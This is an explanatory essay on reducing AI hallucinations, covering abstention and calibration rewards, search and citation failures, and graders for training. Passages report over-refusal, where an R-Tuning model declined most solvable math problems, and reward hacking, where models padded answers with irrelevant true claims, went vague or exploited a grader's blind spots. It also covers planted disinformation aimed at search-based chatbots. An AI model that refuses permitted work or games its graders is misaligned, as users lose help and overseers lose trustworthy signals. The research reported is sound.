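Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. Some of those answers will contain facts the model never learned in pretraining. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested how learning such facts affects a model. They asked Google's PaLM 2-S each question 170 times and counted a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer. During fine-tuning, the model learned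 unknown facts slowly, and as it learned them it got worse at recalling facts it already knew. After long fine-tuning on unknown facts alone, it correctly answered 56% of the test questions whose answers it had reliably known before. Stopping the training early kept that figure at 96%.

Teaching a model new facts can make it forget old ones, apparently because the new facts disturb what it has stored about similar things. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) taught models invented facts. Facts about things with realistic names, such as a made-up city called Bergadena, made the models forget real facts, but even a million facts about things with random codes for names did almost no harm. This is evidence against an explanation that had been popular, that a model trained to imitate answers it has no basis for picks up a habit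 of guessing. If that habit were the main cause, both kinds of facts should have caused similar forgetting.

That also suggested a remedy. Kaplan and colleagues saved a copy of the model early in fine-tuning and penalised later versions when their predictions drifted from the copy's. In a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, the penalty cut the loss of accuracy on old facts from about 15 percentage points to 2, and the model learned the new facts almost as well. In fine-tuning on ordinary examples of instructions and replies, the loss fell from 7.4 points to 1.7. Developers can therefore avoid most of this damage with few drawbacks, at least in small models.

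Developers can also use the unknown facts to teach a model to abstain. Gekhman and colleagues took a training set in which half the facts were unknown and replaced the answers to those questions with "I don't know". The model then answered 59% of the test questions and got 62% of those right. Correct answers fell from 43% to about 36% of all questions, but wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22%.

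*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) describes a slightly older method that keeps the correct answer in every training example. The method adds "I am sure" if the model answered that question correctly before fine-tuning and "I am unsure" if it didn't. The researchers trained models with up to 13 billion parameters this way and reported that the ability to refuse carried over to new tasks.

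A later test was much less encouraging. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on factual questions using a version of R-Tuning that replaced the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". They then gave it school mathematics problems. The original model had solved 83% of these, but the trained model solved 2.4% and declined to answer 91%. It was refusing many problems that the original model could solve, a failure known as over-refusal.

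### A separate score for "I don't know"

A list of questions the model can't answer also goes out of date as training changes the model. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because it scores the model's current answers. In Wei and colleagues' own method, the reward is 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer.

This changes what the model learns from the earlier group of ten attempts, with one correct, six wrong and three abstentions. The group's average score is now −0.5. Abstentions score above the average whenever wrong attempts outnumber correct ones, so training makes them more likely here, along with the correct answer. If six attempts were correct and only one was wrong, the average would be 0.5, and training would make abstentions less likely.

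Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other sets. The models answered once from memory and once with retrieved documents. The table compares results under the usual right-or-wrong reward and the three-valued one, as shares of all questions.

| Model and setting | Correct, right-or-wrong reward | Correct, three-valued reward | Wrong, right-or-wrong reward | Wrong, three-valued reward |
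|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, from memory | 36.7% | 31.0% | 63.3% | 20.5% |
| Qwen, from memory | 28.6% | 18.6% | 70.6% | 12.9% |
| Llama, with documents | 52.2% | 44.4% | 47.7% | 18.8% |
| Qwen, with documents | 47.9% | 37.6% | 50.1% | 14.6% |

The three-valued reward lowered accuracy by 6 to 10 points but removed between 3.4 and 7.5 wrong answers for each correct one lost. Compared with the original models, which had received neither kind of training, accuracy fell by at most about 4 points, and for Llama with documents it rose by almost 7. The method also avoided R-Tuning's failure in mathematics. Llama trained with the three-valued reward solved 85% of the problems and declined to answer under 3%.

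A developer can change how often a model abstains by changing r, the reward for abstaining. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1, an answer with probability p of being right earns 2p − 1 on average. The model should therefore answer only when p is above (1 + r)/2, which is the threshold rule on another scale. Wei and colleagues tried three values of r with Llama on CRAG. Raising r from −0.5 to 0 removed about seven wrong answers for each correct one lost. Raising it again to 0.5 removed more correct answers than wrong ones.

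*Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) varied the same reward in two smaller models, Granite 3.3 2B and Qwen3 4B, on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. Each model's cells show the percentages of questions it answered correctly, answered wrongly and declined to answer.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold it implies | Granite | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
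| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

Qwen became steadily more cautious, but Granite went from answering nearly everything to answering nothing. The arithmetic suggests why. Before training, Granite got about 47% of the questions right when it had to answer. To a model that can't tell its good answers from its bad ones, every answer has a 47% chance of being right, which is worth giving at a threshold of 37.5% but not at 50%. Qwen started at 67.5%, above every threshold in the table. A reward that makes one model suitably careful can therefore make a weaker one useless, and a developer has to choose it again for each model and subject. (The test had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points could be due to chance, but Granite's collapse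 could not.)

Google also sharply reduced its models' wrong answers and lost only a little accuracy. Artificial Analysis doesn't explain what training produced that result, and Google may not have used a three-valued reward.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

A model trained to abstain below one confidence threshold is hard to use for a job that needs a different one. Developers can instead have the model answer every question and state its confidence, so that the product can hide answers whose confidence is too low for a particular job. Training then has to reward the model for stating its confidence accurately.

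Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, provide one by adding a penalty to the usual reward. The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and "correct" counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

Suppose the answer's true chance of being right is p. A right answer then earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q², so the average reward is

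p(1 − (1 − q)²) − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

Only the last term depends on the stated confidence. It is never positive and is zero when q equals p, so the model gets the highest average reward by stating the true probability. For an answer with a 30% chance of being right, stating a confidence of 0.3 gives an average reward of 0.09, while stating 0.9 gives −0.27. The ordinary reward would average 0.3 in both cases.

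The best achievable average reward is p², which rises with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. If the reward were only the penalty, a model could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer with zero confidence. The logarithmic penalty used in pretraining would cause the same problem even with the point for a correct answer. An answer with a 30% chance of being right, given with 30% confidence, would earn about −0.31 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence would earn 0. Damani and colleagues prove that the squared penalty avoids this problem because it can never exceed the value of a correct answer.

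The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from different paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs, so many questions were hard or impossible to answer from the text. With the ordinary reward, the model's stated confidence differed from its accuracy by 37 percentage points on average. With the new reward, the gap was 3 points, and accuracy was almost the same, at 62.1% instead of 63.0%. The model also wrote a passage assessing its uncertainty, which made its replies nearly three times as long. When the researchers left that passage out, the gap was still only 9 points.

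The model's confidence was much less accurate on new subjects. On six other sets of questions, ranging from trivia to graduate-level science, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 21 points. That was a large improvement on the 46 points after ordinary training and the base model's 40. But it is still too large for a developer to promise that a product will show only answers with a 90% chance of being right. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that couldn't all be true.

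Training a model to judge its confidence better can also damage its other abilities. In a separate experiment on mathematics, the researchers first fine-tuned the model on 500 worked examples of assessing uncertainty. On other subjects, this gave the best calibration of any method, but accuracy dropped to 43.8%, compared with 50.9% without the examples and 47.8% for the base model.

### Checking long answers against documents

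All of these rewards need a question with a single answer that software can mark, but a biography or an explanation may contain dozens of claims, some true and some false. *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) at Meta, describes a reward for these longer answers. A language model splits the answer into separate claims, a search engine looks for evidence on each, and a language model checks whether the evidence supports the claim. The original software for these checks took about two minutes per answer, far too slow for training, and the Meta team cut this to under five seconds.

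Rewarding Llama 3.1 8B only for the share of its claims that were supported raised that share from 45% to about 70%, but made its answers less useful. A judge model chose them over the original model's answers only 43.5% of the time. Adding a reward for including more supported claims raised the share to 74.5%, but the judge model then chose the trained model's answers only 36.9% of the time. True but irrelevant statements scored well, so training encouraged them. In an early experiment, the answer to a question about who Leon Wildes was identified him as an immigration attorney, stated that details of his work were not readily available, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

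The researchers closed this loophole by replacing the reward for more claims with one for beating the original answer on overall quality, as judged by another model. With the new reward, 68% of the claims had support, each answer contained 23% more supported claims than the original model's, and the judge preferred the new answers 54% of the time. However, this solution depends on a model's opinion of what makes an answer good, and that kind of judgement can reward pleasing errors. The researchers did not have people check the final answers, because they considered it too expensive.

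*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler reward. A language model compares the whole answer with documents from the web, and the answer earns 0 if the documents contradict any part of it and 1 otherwise. An answer with one false date therefore earns 0, the same as an answer with ten. "I don't know" earns 1, since no document contradicts it.

Training also penalizes the model for moving too far from its original version, which helps keep it from refusing everything because the penalty favors keeping a correct answer over replacing it. After training, Qwen3 8B's biographies shrank from an average of 30 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6, so nearly all the claims it dropped were false. On short questions about obscure subjects, it declined to answer 55% of the time. Correct answers fell from about 20% of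 questions to 18%, and wrong ones from 71% to 27%. When the researchers made it guess, it was as accurate as before, so it hadn't lost any knowledge.

When the researchers weakened the penalty for moving away from the original model, the model began to write very short, uninformative answers. Vague answers are a natural way to exploit this reward, because few documents could contradict a statement such as "she had a distinguished career." An invented detail about someone obscure can also go unpenalized if the documents don't mention the subject. The reward measures only whether the documents visibly contradict an answer, which is a weaker test than whether evidence supports it.

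The model's average score on ten tests of general ability, including mathematics, programming and following instructions, stayed about the same. This was partly because the researchers stopped training whenever any of the scores fell by more than 10%. But a model trained with a graded reward based on checked claims did worse under the same rule, and its score on one test of open-ended chat fell from 54.7 to 42.2. These methods are recent enough that *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses both kinds of reward as its standard for comparison.

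The method reduces false claims but does not come close to eliminating them. After training, more than a third of the claims in the biographies Qwen wrote were still false. The models tested were small and answered from memory, and a leading model would start with fewer errors.

### Whether the lesson carries over

Developers can't train a model on every question people will ask, so it has to learn when to abstain on questions it hasn't seen. The evidence that models can learn this is mixed. A model trained with R-Tuning also refused mathematics problems it could solve, while training with the three-valued reward did not harm mathematics performance. Accurate confidence carried over only partly to new subjects.

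Anthropic ran into a related problem with other kinds of behaviour in 2026. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues found that training a model on cases resembling a test of its conduct improved its score on that test but not its results in separate audits. Training on quite different material, such as giving people advice about ethical dilemmas, had broader benefits. In December, Jack Lindsey of the company's interpretability team wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Neither source is about factual questions, but both give reason to test abstention on subjects that differ from the training examples. A developer who tests abstention only on short trivia questions could easily miss over-refusal in medicine or confident errors in law.

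### The errors that remain

Abstention training is best at stopping guesses. Wei and colleagues selected a set of hard questions that almost no method answered correctly. A model trained with the right-or-wrong reward gave wrong answers to nearly all of them, while one trained with the three-valued reward declined 84.5% and got the other 15.5% wrong. The second model would mislead people much less often on such questions, although the training adds nothing to what it knows.

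Errors that a model makes consistently are harder to train away. Suppose a model gives the same false date in all ten attempts at a question. Under the three-valued reward, every attempt scores −1, which is also the group's average, so training has no better attempt to reinforce. Jha and colleagues saw this difficulty on competition mathematics, where Granite almost never said "I don't know" before training and never did afterwards. Its accuracy rose to 66%, but the other 34% of its answers were wrong. They tried teaching it to abstain first, by fine-tuning it on examples with a random 30% of the answers replaced by "I don't know". After reinforcement learning, that version got 26% wrong but only 35% right, so it lost about four correct answers for each wrong one it avoided.

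A confidence reward scores the same wrong answer differently depending on how confident the model is. If the model repeats a false date with a confidence of 0.9 in one attempt and 0.4 in another, the first scores −0.81 and the second −0.16, so training favours the lower figure. But how well the model learns to doubt other false answers depends on its internal signals of whether an answer is right, which are often weak. On new subjects, Damani and colleagues' model had more confidence in a right answer than in a wrong one only about 68% of the time. A product that hid low-confidence answers would therefore still show many false ones and hide many true ones.

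## What search and citation fix, and what they do not

A system that searches the web before answering doesn't have to rely on a model's unreliable sense of what it remembers. The gain is large on short questions. In Kalai and colleagues' test, GPT-5 answered about half of SimpleQA's questions correctly from memory. With reasoning and web search, it has reached 95.1%, according to *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026). That is close to the highest possible score, because about 3% of SimpleQA's questions or answers are probably faulty.

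Search also improves longer answers, such as the short biographies that the FActScore test checks for false claims. Without web browsing, 24.2% of o3's claims and 3.7% of those from GPT-5's reasoning version were wrong, according to OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*. With browsing, the rates fell to 5.7% and 1.0%, according to OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, so search removed about three-quarters of each model's errors. In Google DeepMind's FACTS suite, Claude 4.5 Opus scored 73.2% on the search questions and 30.6% on the memory questions, Hacks/Hackers reports.

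Tests like these mostly cover subjects that the web documents well. Systems with search do much worse on specialised questions, and they can go wrong at any stage between the question and the link at the end of the answer.

### Following one question through a search

Suppose a parent in Glasgow asks an assistant how much the Scottish Child Payment is worth each week. The rate normally changes every April, so the model's training text contains several old rates and may not include the current one.

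The model searches by writing a short command, which the surrounding software carries out. If it starts writing an answer instead, no search takes place. Hugging Face's *LLM Hallucinations* describes an informal experiment with questions about US Supreme Court cases from 2025, too recent for the models to have learned. Without search results, every model tested gave false facts every time, according to a Llama model that marked the answers.

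Familiarity may make a model less likely to search. Fan and colleagues wrote 350 short questions, some about invented artworks and research papers and others about real but obscure ones. Models declined to answer more often when the item was invented and guessed more often when it was real but obscure. The researchers suspect that a real but obscure item leaves just enough trace in the training data to prompt a guess. The models couldn't search in that experiment, but the same partial knowledge might lead a model that can search not to. The Scottish Child Payment is a familiar name, so a model might well give an old rate without searching.

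If the model does search, its query may be too vague. "Child payment amount" could return pages about a different benefit, and a query without the year could return the rate for the wrong year. A better system reads the results and searches again if they don't answer the question.

Next, the software has to choose a few pages from many. For example, the program that checks answers for HalluHard gets five candidate sources from each search and typically takes up to two web pages and one PDF. It then cuts their text into blocks and keeps only the most relevant ones, about 1,500 words in all. To judge relevance, it turns each block into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compares that list with the one for the claim. In such a comparison, a page about last year's rate can match the parent's question just as well as a page about this year's.

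Lexis+ AI, a legal assistant, made an error of this kind in the Stanford study of legal research tools by Magesh and colleagues. When the researchers asked what standard US courts apply to abortion restrictions, it gave the "undue burden" test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*. That case is real and on the right subject, but the Supreme Court had overruled it in 2022.

The model can also misread the right page. A September 2026 test in Earn Honest Dollar's *Calling the AI bluff* used pairs of web pages that were identical except for one row. One page in each pair gave the answer, such as a product's current price, and the other left it out. Both contained a decoy, such as "Was $493.00". Sixteen models had to extract the answer, or return nothing if it was missing. When the answer was missing, they made up a value 70.7% of the time. Telling them to leave missing fields empty and not to guess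 reduced that to 20.2%.

| Model | Invented values, no instruction | Invented values, told not to guess |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14 of 36 | 1 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30 of 36 | 6 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24 of 36 | 5 of 36 |
| Solar Pro 4 | 35 of 36 | 19 of 36 |

This was a single run by a small marketplace where AI agents sell services to one another. The scores cover only the pages where the answer was missing, so they don't measure whether the instruction also made models leave out answers that were there. Still, two sentences in a prompt removed most of the errors, so many products probably contain similar mistakes that their developers could easily prevent. Three commercial extraction services also received the instruction, and one of them, Firecrawl, still made up a value on 24 of 36 pages.

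When the model writes its answer, it draws on its weights as well as the pages, and the two can conflict. *We Called a Real Release a Hallucination* (Churchill, 2026) describes a case at Workloft, a small firm that uses a cheap model to pick out news about AI. In August 2026 the model reported that Anthropic had published a standard for AI agents operating laboratory equipment, and that one user had cut the time to re-lock a quantum computer's laser from 150 seconds to 6. The next stage of the process rejected the item as a probable hallucination because it didn't sound like Anthropic. Opening the announcement showed that the item was true. Some suspicion was reasonable, since the item was a model's summary, but it was based on what seemed plausible, not on the evidence.

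Finally, the model attaches a citation, which may not support the claim. Fan and colleagues give the example of a claim that SimpleQA contains questions about "time-sensitive knowledge", which cites the paper that introduced SimpleQA. The reference is correct, but the paper says that the answers should not change over time. A reader who clicked the link and saw the right title would probably be satisfied. For our parent in Glasgow, the equivalent would be an old rate with a link to a genuine government page about who can apply.

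### What HalluHard found

HalluHard measures how often this happens. It has 950 starting questions, with 250 each on law, academic research and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. The answers require explanation, not just a name or date. For one question, the model must list five libraries in the programming language Scala that do a particular job, which could easily lead it to make up the fifth. Half of the research questions come from little-known papers with 5 to 30 citations, and half from papers with more than 1,000.

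After the model answers, a second model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions. Each question includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims. A program then splits the answers into separate claims and checks whether each cited source exists and supports the claim. It reads the full text, including PDFs, because a search engine's short extract can easily miss a table or footnote. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. In programming, where answers seldom cite anything, the whole answer fails if its code installs, imports or calls something that doesn't exist.

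To limit the cost, Fan and colleagues used 100 starting questions in each of the first three fields and checked five claims per answer. They used all 200 programming questions. The table gives the percentage of claims that failed or, for programming, the percentage of whole answers that failed. GPT-5.2 used reasoning in both columns.

| Field | GPT-5.2, no search | GPT-5.2, search | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search |
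|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 33.5 | 35.6 | 44.8 | 33.0 |
| Research | 75.3 | 52.6 | 84.0 | 29.6 |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0 | 48.8 | 85.6 | 29.2 |
| Programming | 32.2 | 15.8 | 25.7 | 29.0 |
| Average | 53.8 | 38.2 | 60.0 | 30.2 |

Search halved Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate and cut GPT-5.2's by more than a quarter. (The summary on HalluHard's *Hallucination Benchmark Leaderboard* gives about 30% for both models with search, which understates GPT-5.2's rate.) The gains varied by subject. With search, GPT-5.2 did slightly worse in law and Opus 4.5 did slightly worse in programming, but both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

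On the research questions, search greatly reduced the share of claims that failed because of the reference itself, for example because the source didn't exist. That share fell from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2 and from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus. But even with search, the source didn't support 51.6% of GPT-5.2's claims or 29.5% of Opus's. Checking that a reference exists, the usual advice after the Avianca case, would therefore miss most of the failures of a system with search.

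Part of the gap between the two models arose because they couldn't open PDFs from the links they found. GPT-5.2 more often found research papers, many of which are available mainly as PDFs, while Opus cited more encyclopedias and similar pages. GPT-5.2 was apparently citing better sources that it hadn't been able to read. The checking program could read PDFs, so a developer could give an assistant the same ability, and at least some of these errors were avoidable.

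Depending on the model, 3% to 20% of the wrong references in the first answer reappeared in later ones. Error rates rose over the conversation in every field except programming, where the follow-up questions tended to get narrower, which gave the models less opportunity to make things up.

A true statement counts as a failure in these percentages if its citation doesn't support it, so they don't mean that a third of what the models wrote was false. The questions are also deliberately difficult, and the checking program is imperfect. On about 120 claims from ten research answers, it agreed with two postgraduates 87.9% of the time about whether the source supported the claim. The postgraduates agreed with each other 92.5% of the time, so some cases must be debatable. Both companies have since released better models, so today's failure rates are probably lower.

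### News and law

In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published a larger study of AI answers to ordinary news questions. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries marked about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. Of all the answers, 31% had serious problems with sources, such as missing or misleading attribution, and 20% had major problems with accuracy, including out-of-date information. Some assistants still named Francis as pope after his death. A user can't tell from such an answer whether the system failed to search or searched and then relied on its memory.

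Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, more than twice the rate of any other assistant, mostly because of its sourcing. All four assistants had access to roughly the same news, so such a large gap suggests that the results depended heavily on how each company built its product.

The legal tools in the Stanford study had an advantage over these assistants because they searched professional databases of cases and statutes instead of the open web. Their makers had advertised them as free of invented citations, or nearly so. Magesh and colleagues found hallucination rates of 17% to 33%, counting both false answers and answers whose source didn't support them. By the same standard, GPT-4 without a legal database had a rate of 43%. Retrieval helped, but the tools still failed often enough that a lawyer would have to read every case they cited.

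Those tests date from 2024, and the tools have changed since. HalluHard partly updates them, because 200 of its 250 legal questions come from the Stanford study. With web search, about a third of the claims from GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 still failed. That rate isn't directly comparable with the Stanford figures, which count whole answers and come from different tools, but it should have been far lower if two years of better models had solved the problem. Legal questions often depend on whether a precedent applies to particular facts, and a model can get that wrong even when it has found the right case.

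### When the web is wrong

HalluHard would usually pass a model that accurately reported a false web page, because it checks whether the source supports the claim but not whether the source is right. Fan and colleagues designed it this way because they treat poor retrieval as a separate problem from hallucination. That makes sense for their purpose, but a user who is given a false claim is no better off because a source supports it.

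Some false pages are harmless until an AI system presents them as fact. In May 2024 Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, suggested mixing glue into pizza sauce to stop the cheese sliding off. The advice came from a joke posted on Reddit about eleven years earlier. A person reading the original thread would have noticed the joking tone, which the summary removed.

Out-of-date pages are probably a more common problem. Search only partly fixes the problem of outdated information because old pages stay online after the facts change. A newspaper article about last year's benefit rate was correct when it was published and may still rank highly. A system can reduce these errors by preferring official pages and checking dates, but many pages don't give a date for each fact.

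People also plant falsehoods for search systems to find. A network of sites known as Pravda republishes pro-Kremlin claims in many languages. It publishes so much, and has so few human readers, that some researchers think it is aimed mainly at AI systems. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten chatbots repeated the network's false claims about a third of the time when asked about them.

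Another study that year, by Maxim Alyukov and colleagues, found a much smaller effect. Four chatbots repeated Kremlin-linked disinformation in 5% of their answers and referred to such sites in 8%, often with a warning that the claims were disputed. The researchers blamed "data voids", subjects that reliable sources haven't covered. If nearly everything written about a made-up event comes from the people who invented it, a search will return their version. The two results probably differ largely because the questions were different. NewsGuard chose claims that the network was known to promote, so its figure is a poor guide to ordinary use, but it shows what can happen when a user asks about one of those claims.

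Search can even make this kind of error more common. In August 2024, the ten chatbots NewsGuard tested declined to answer 31% of its questions about false news claims and repeated the falsehood in 18% of their answers. A year later they declined none and repeated the falsehood in 35%. NewsGuard linked the change to web search, which let the chatbots answer questions about recent events. They had declined some of the earlier questions because they lacked information, and the information they later found sometimes led them to repeat the falsehood.

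### Whether stored knowledge still matters

In OpenAI's biography tests, which covered well-documented facts, access to the web made more difference than the size of the model. Without browsing, the smallest reasoning version of GPT-5 got 7.8% of its claims wrong, about twice the largest version's 3.7%. With browsing, the smallest version's rate fell to 2.1%, lower than the largest version's rate without it. The middle-sized version got 1.0% wrong with browsing, the same as the largest. These results suggest that a model may not need to remember many facts if it can look them up.

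But a system needs some knowledge to search well. Without stored knowledge of *Dobbs*, the decision that overruled *Casey*, a model has no particular reason to check whether *Casey* is still good law. Without any knowledge of cooking, it can't easily identify the glue recipe as a joke. Stored knowledge can also mislead, as it did at Workloft, so a model has to treat an odd result as a reason to look further, not as proof that the page is wrong.

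The other objection is that nobody can look up every sentence. HalluHard's checking program allows up to five searches per claim. Ten research answers contained about 120 claims, or 12 each, so a single answer could need 60 searches. The search fees were about one US cent per answer, though running the model that reads the results cost more. The postgraduates needed around ten hours to check the ten answers by hand.

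Automatic checking is practical in many more cases than people sometimes suppose. A few cents and a few minutes are trivial for a legal brief, but too much for a question about how long to boil an egg. The delay may also shrink, since the simpler check that Meta's researchers used in training took under five seconds per answer.

A checker's accuracy is a harder limit to overcome than its cost. Suppose an answer contains 100 claims, 30 of which their sources don't support, and a checker with HalluHard's 87.9% agreement deletes every claim it judges unsupported. If its error rate is the same for supported and unsupported claims, it will delete about 26 of the unsupported claims and miss about 4, and it will also delete 8 or 9 supported ones. The share of unsupported claims would fall from 30% to about 6%, which is a large improvement for a system that people use for legal or medical work. But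 each remaining unsupported claim would have a real link and would have passed a check, so readers would have less reason than before to open the source.

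## Training toward truth when no one can check the answer

A program that checks citations passes some false claims and rejects some true ones. In mathematics, developers have a checker that almost never accepts a false proof, which largely explains why AI has improved much faster at mathematics than at getting facts right.

### Why mathematics and programming moved first

Lean is a programming language for mathematics. A person or a model writes a theorem and its proof as code, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from earlier ones. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture with consequences for how prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with Anthropic's Claude. It ran to about 17 million lines, far more than anyone could read.

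The people who maintain Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified the proof a day later. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two separate tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement, and several independently written checkers accepted every step. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein repeated the check on university computers and is writing a guide to the proof. His draft, which he describes in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), has 265 pages and still relies on thirteen statements that it doesn't prove. Mathematicians therefore knew the proof was correct before they had a full account of it in ordinary mathematical language.

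Lean doesn't check whether a theorem says what people think it says. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so the version in the post is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, and only a person who knows the real theorem would notice the mistake. The post also reports that OpenAI published Lean code with 290 mathematics papers in October 2026, and that for about 38 of them the code doesn't even state the main theorem. (OpenAI never said that it did.)

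The kernel can have bugs too. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an invalid "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance, that Lean accepted. Lean's developers released a fix one hour after receiving a report of the bug, according to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) adds that nanoda, an independent checker, had a different bug but not this one. This is a good reason to run several checkers, as people did for the Riemann hypothesis.

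With a checker this reliable, a model can be wrong most of the time and still be useful. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that an AI agent solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, for a few hundred dollars each. A simpler agent, which alternated between writing a proof and checking it in Lean, solved the same nine but cost more on the hardest. The agents failed on more than 97% of the problems, but Lean rejected the false proofs, so nobody had to read hundreds of plausible ones. Developers can also use the result of Lean's check as a training reward, as often as they like, without paying anyone to judge an answer.

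Programming works much the same way, with a test suite instead of a kernel. Tests are less reliable, since a program can pass all of them and still fail on an input they leave out. But a programmer who finds such a failure can add a test for it.

### Graders for claims about the world

A proof checker cannot work out facts such as how much the Scottish Child Payment is worth. To train a model on these facts, developers rely on human labels, documents or another model's judgement. But people sometimes prefer a pleasing answer to a true one, documents go out of date, and the judging model may lack the correct information too.

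Even a fairly good grader lets through many errors. Suppose a model produces 1,000 answers, of which 300 are true, and a grader accepts 95% of the true ones and 10% of the false ones. The grader then accepts 285 true answers and 70 false ones, so about 20% of the accepted answers are false.

| | True | False | False share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers produced | 300 | 700 | 70% |
| Answers accepted | 285 | 70 | 20% |

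The grader gives the right verdict on 915 of the 1,000 answers, yet about one in five of the answers it accepts is false. That share is much higher on harder questions, where fewer answers are true. If only 50 of the 1,000 were true, the grader would accept 47 or 48 true answers and 95 false ones, so two-thirds of the accepted answers would be false. The method that works for proofs therefore fails here. A model can make 10,000 attempts at a theorem and keep the one that Lean accepts, but if it made 10,000 attempts at a hard question, this grader would accept about 1,000 false answers along with any true ones.

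### How training for acceptance can raise the false share

The 20% describes the answers before training. What happens next depends on whether the grader's mistakes follow a pattern. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses graders that make mistakes at random, using the quantity

J = 1 − (share of true answers rejected) − (share of false answers accepted)

Training makes true answers more common when J is positive and less common when it is negative. For the grader in the example, J is 1 − 0.05 − 0.10 = 0.85, so training would help.

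In practice, random grading mistakes seem to do little damage. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) trained a model to write programs while deliberately corrupting the test results. When the grader accepted 5% of failing programs and rejected 5% of passing ones, the model's best average score was 0.892. When the grader accepted half of the failing programs, the score was still 0.878. Most settings had only one run, so small differences mean little.

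Real graders, however, tend to repeat the same kinds of mistakes, and a model can learn to exploit them. Suppose the grader in the example tends to accept false answers that mention an official report. The model learns to mention one every time, and the grader now accepts 60% of its false answers instead of 10%. If the model's knowledge hasn't changed, the grader accepts 285 true answers and 420 false ones. The acceptance rate has doubled, from about 36% to 71%, and the false share of accepted answers has tripled to 60%. A developer watching only the acceptance rate would think training was going well.

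Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when the false share grows. They divide answers into correct ones (G), false ones that the grader accepts (H) and rejected ones (N), and assume that the grader accepts every correct answer. For each group, s is the direction in which the model's weights would have to move to make that group more likely. If q is the false share of accepted answers, it grows when

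(s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

The second term is never negative and grows as q rises, so false answers can help produce more false answers. The first term can be negative, but it is positive when a change that favours correct answers over rejected ones also favours accepted errors over correct answers, as might happen if training taught the model a confident tone. In the simplest model, with one adjustable score for each group, the left side becomes 2q − 1, so the false share grows only if it is already above half, and the 20% in the example would shrink. A neural network is less predictable because one adjustment affects many answers.

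Moya and colleagues also prove that a developer can't detect the problem from the training record alone, because the record of an accepted answer looks the same whether the answer is true or false. Someone has to audit a sample of accepted answers using better information. Even a small sample may help a lot. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model's accuracy first rose under a model grader, then dropped sharply while its reward kept rising. Giving the grader the correct answer for just 1% of the prompts prevented the drop. Developers can therefore prevent some of this damage where reliable answers exist for even a few questions.

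### What a model learns from a judge model

Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, tested whether a grader's knowledge passes to the model it trains. They ran 814 training runs with two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters each. The models answered short factual questions from memory. An answer earned 1 point if the grader accepted it and 0 if the grader rejected it, while "I don't know" earned half a point.

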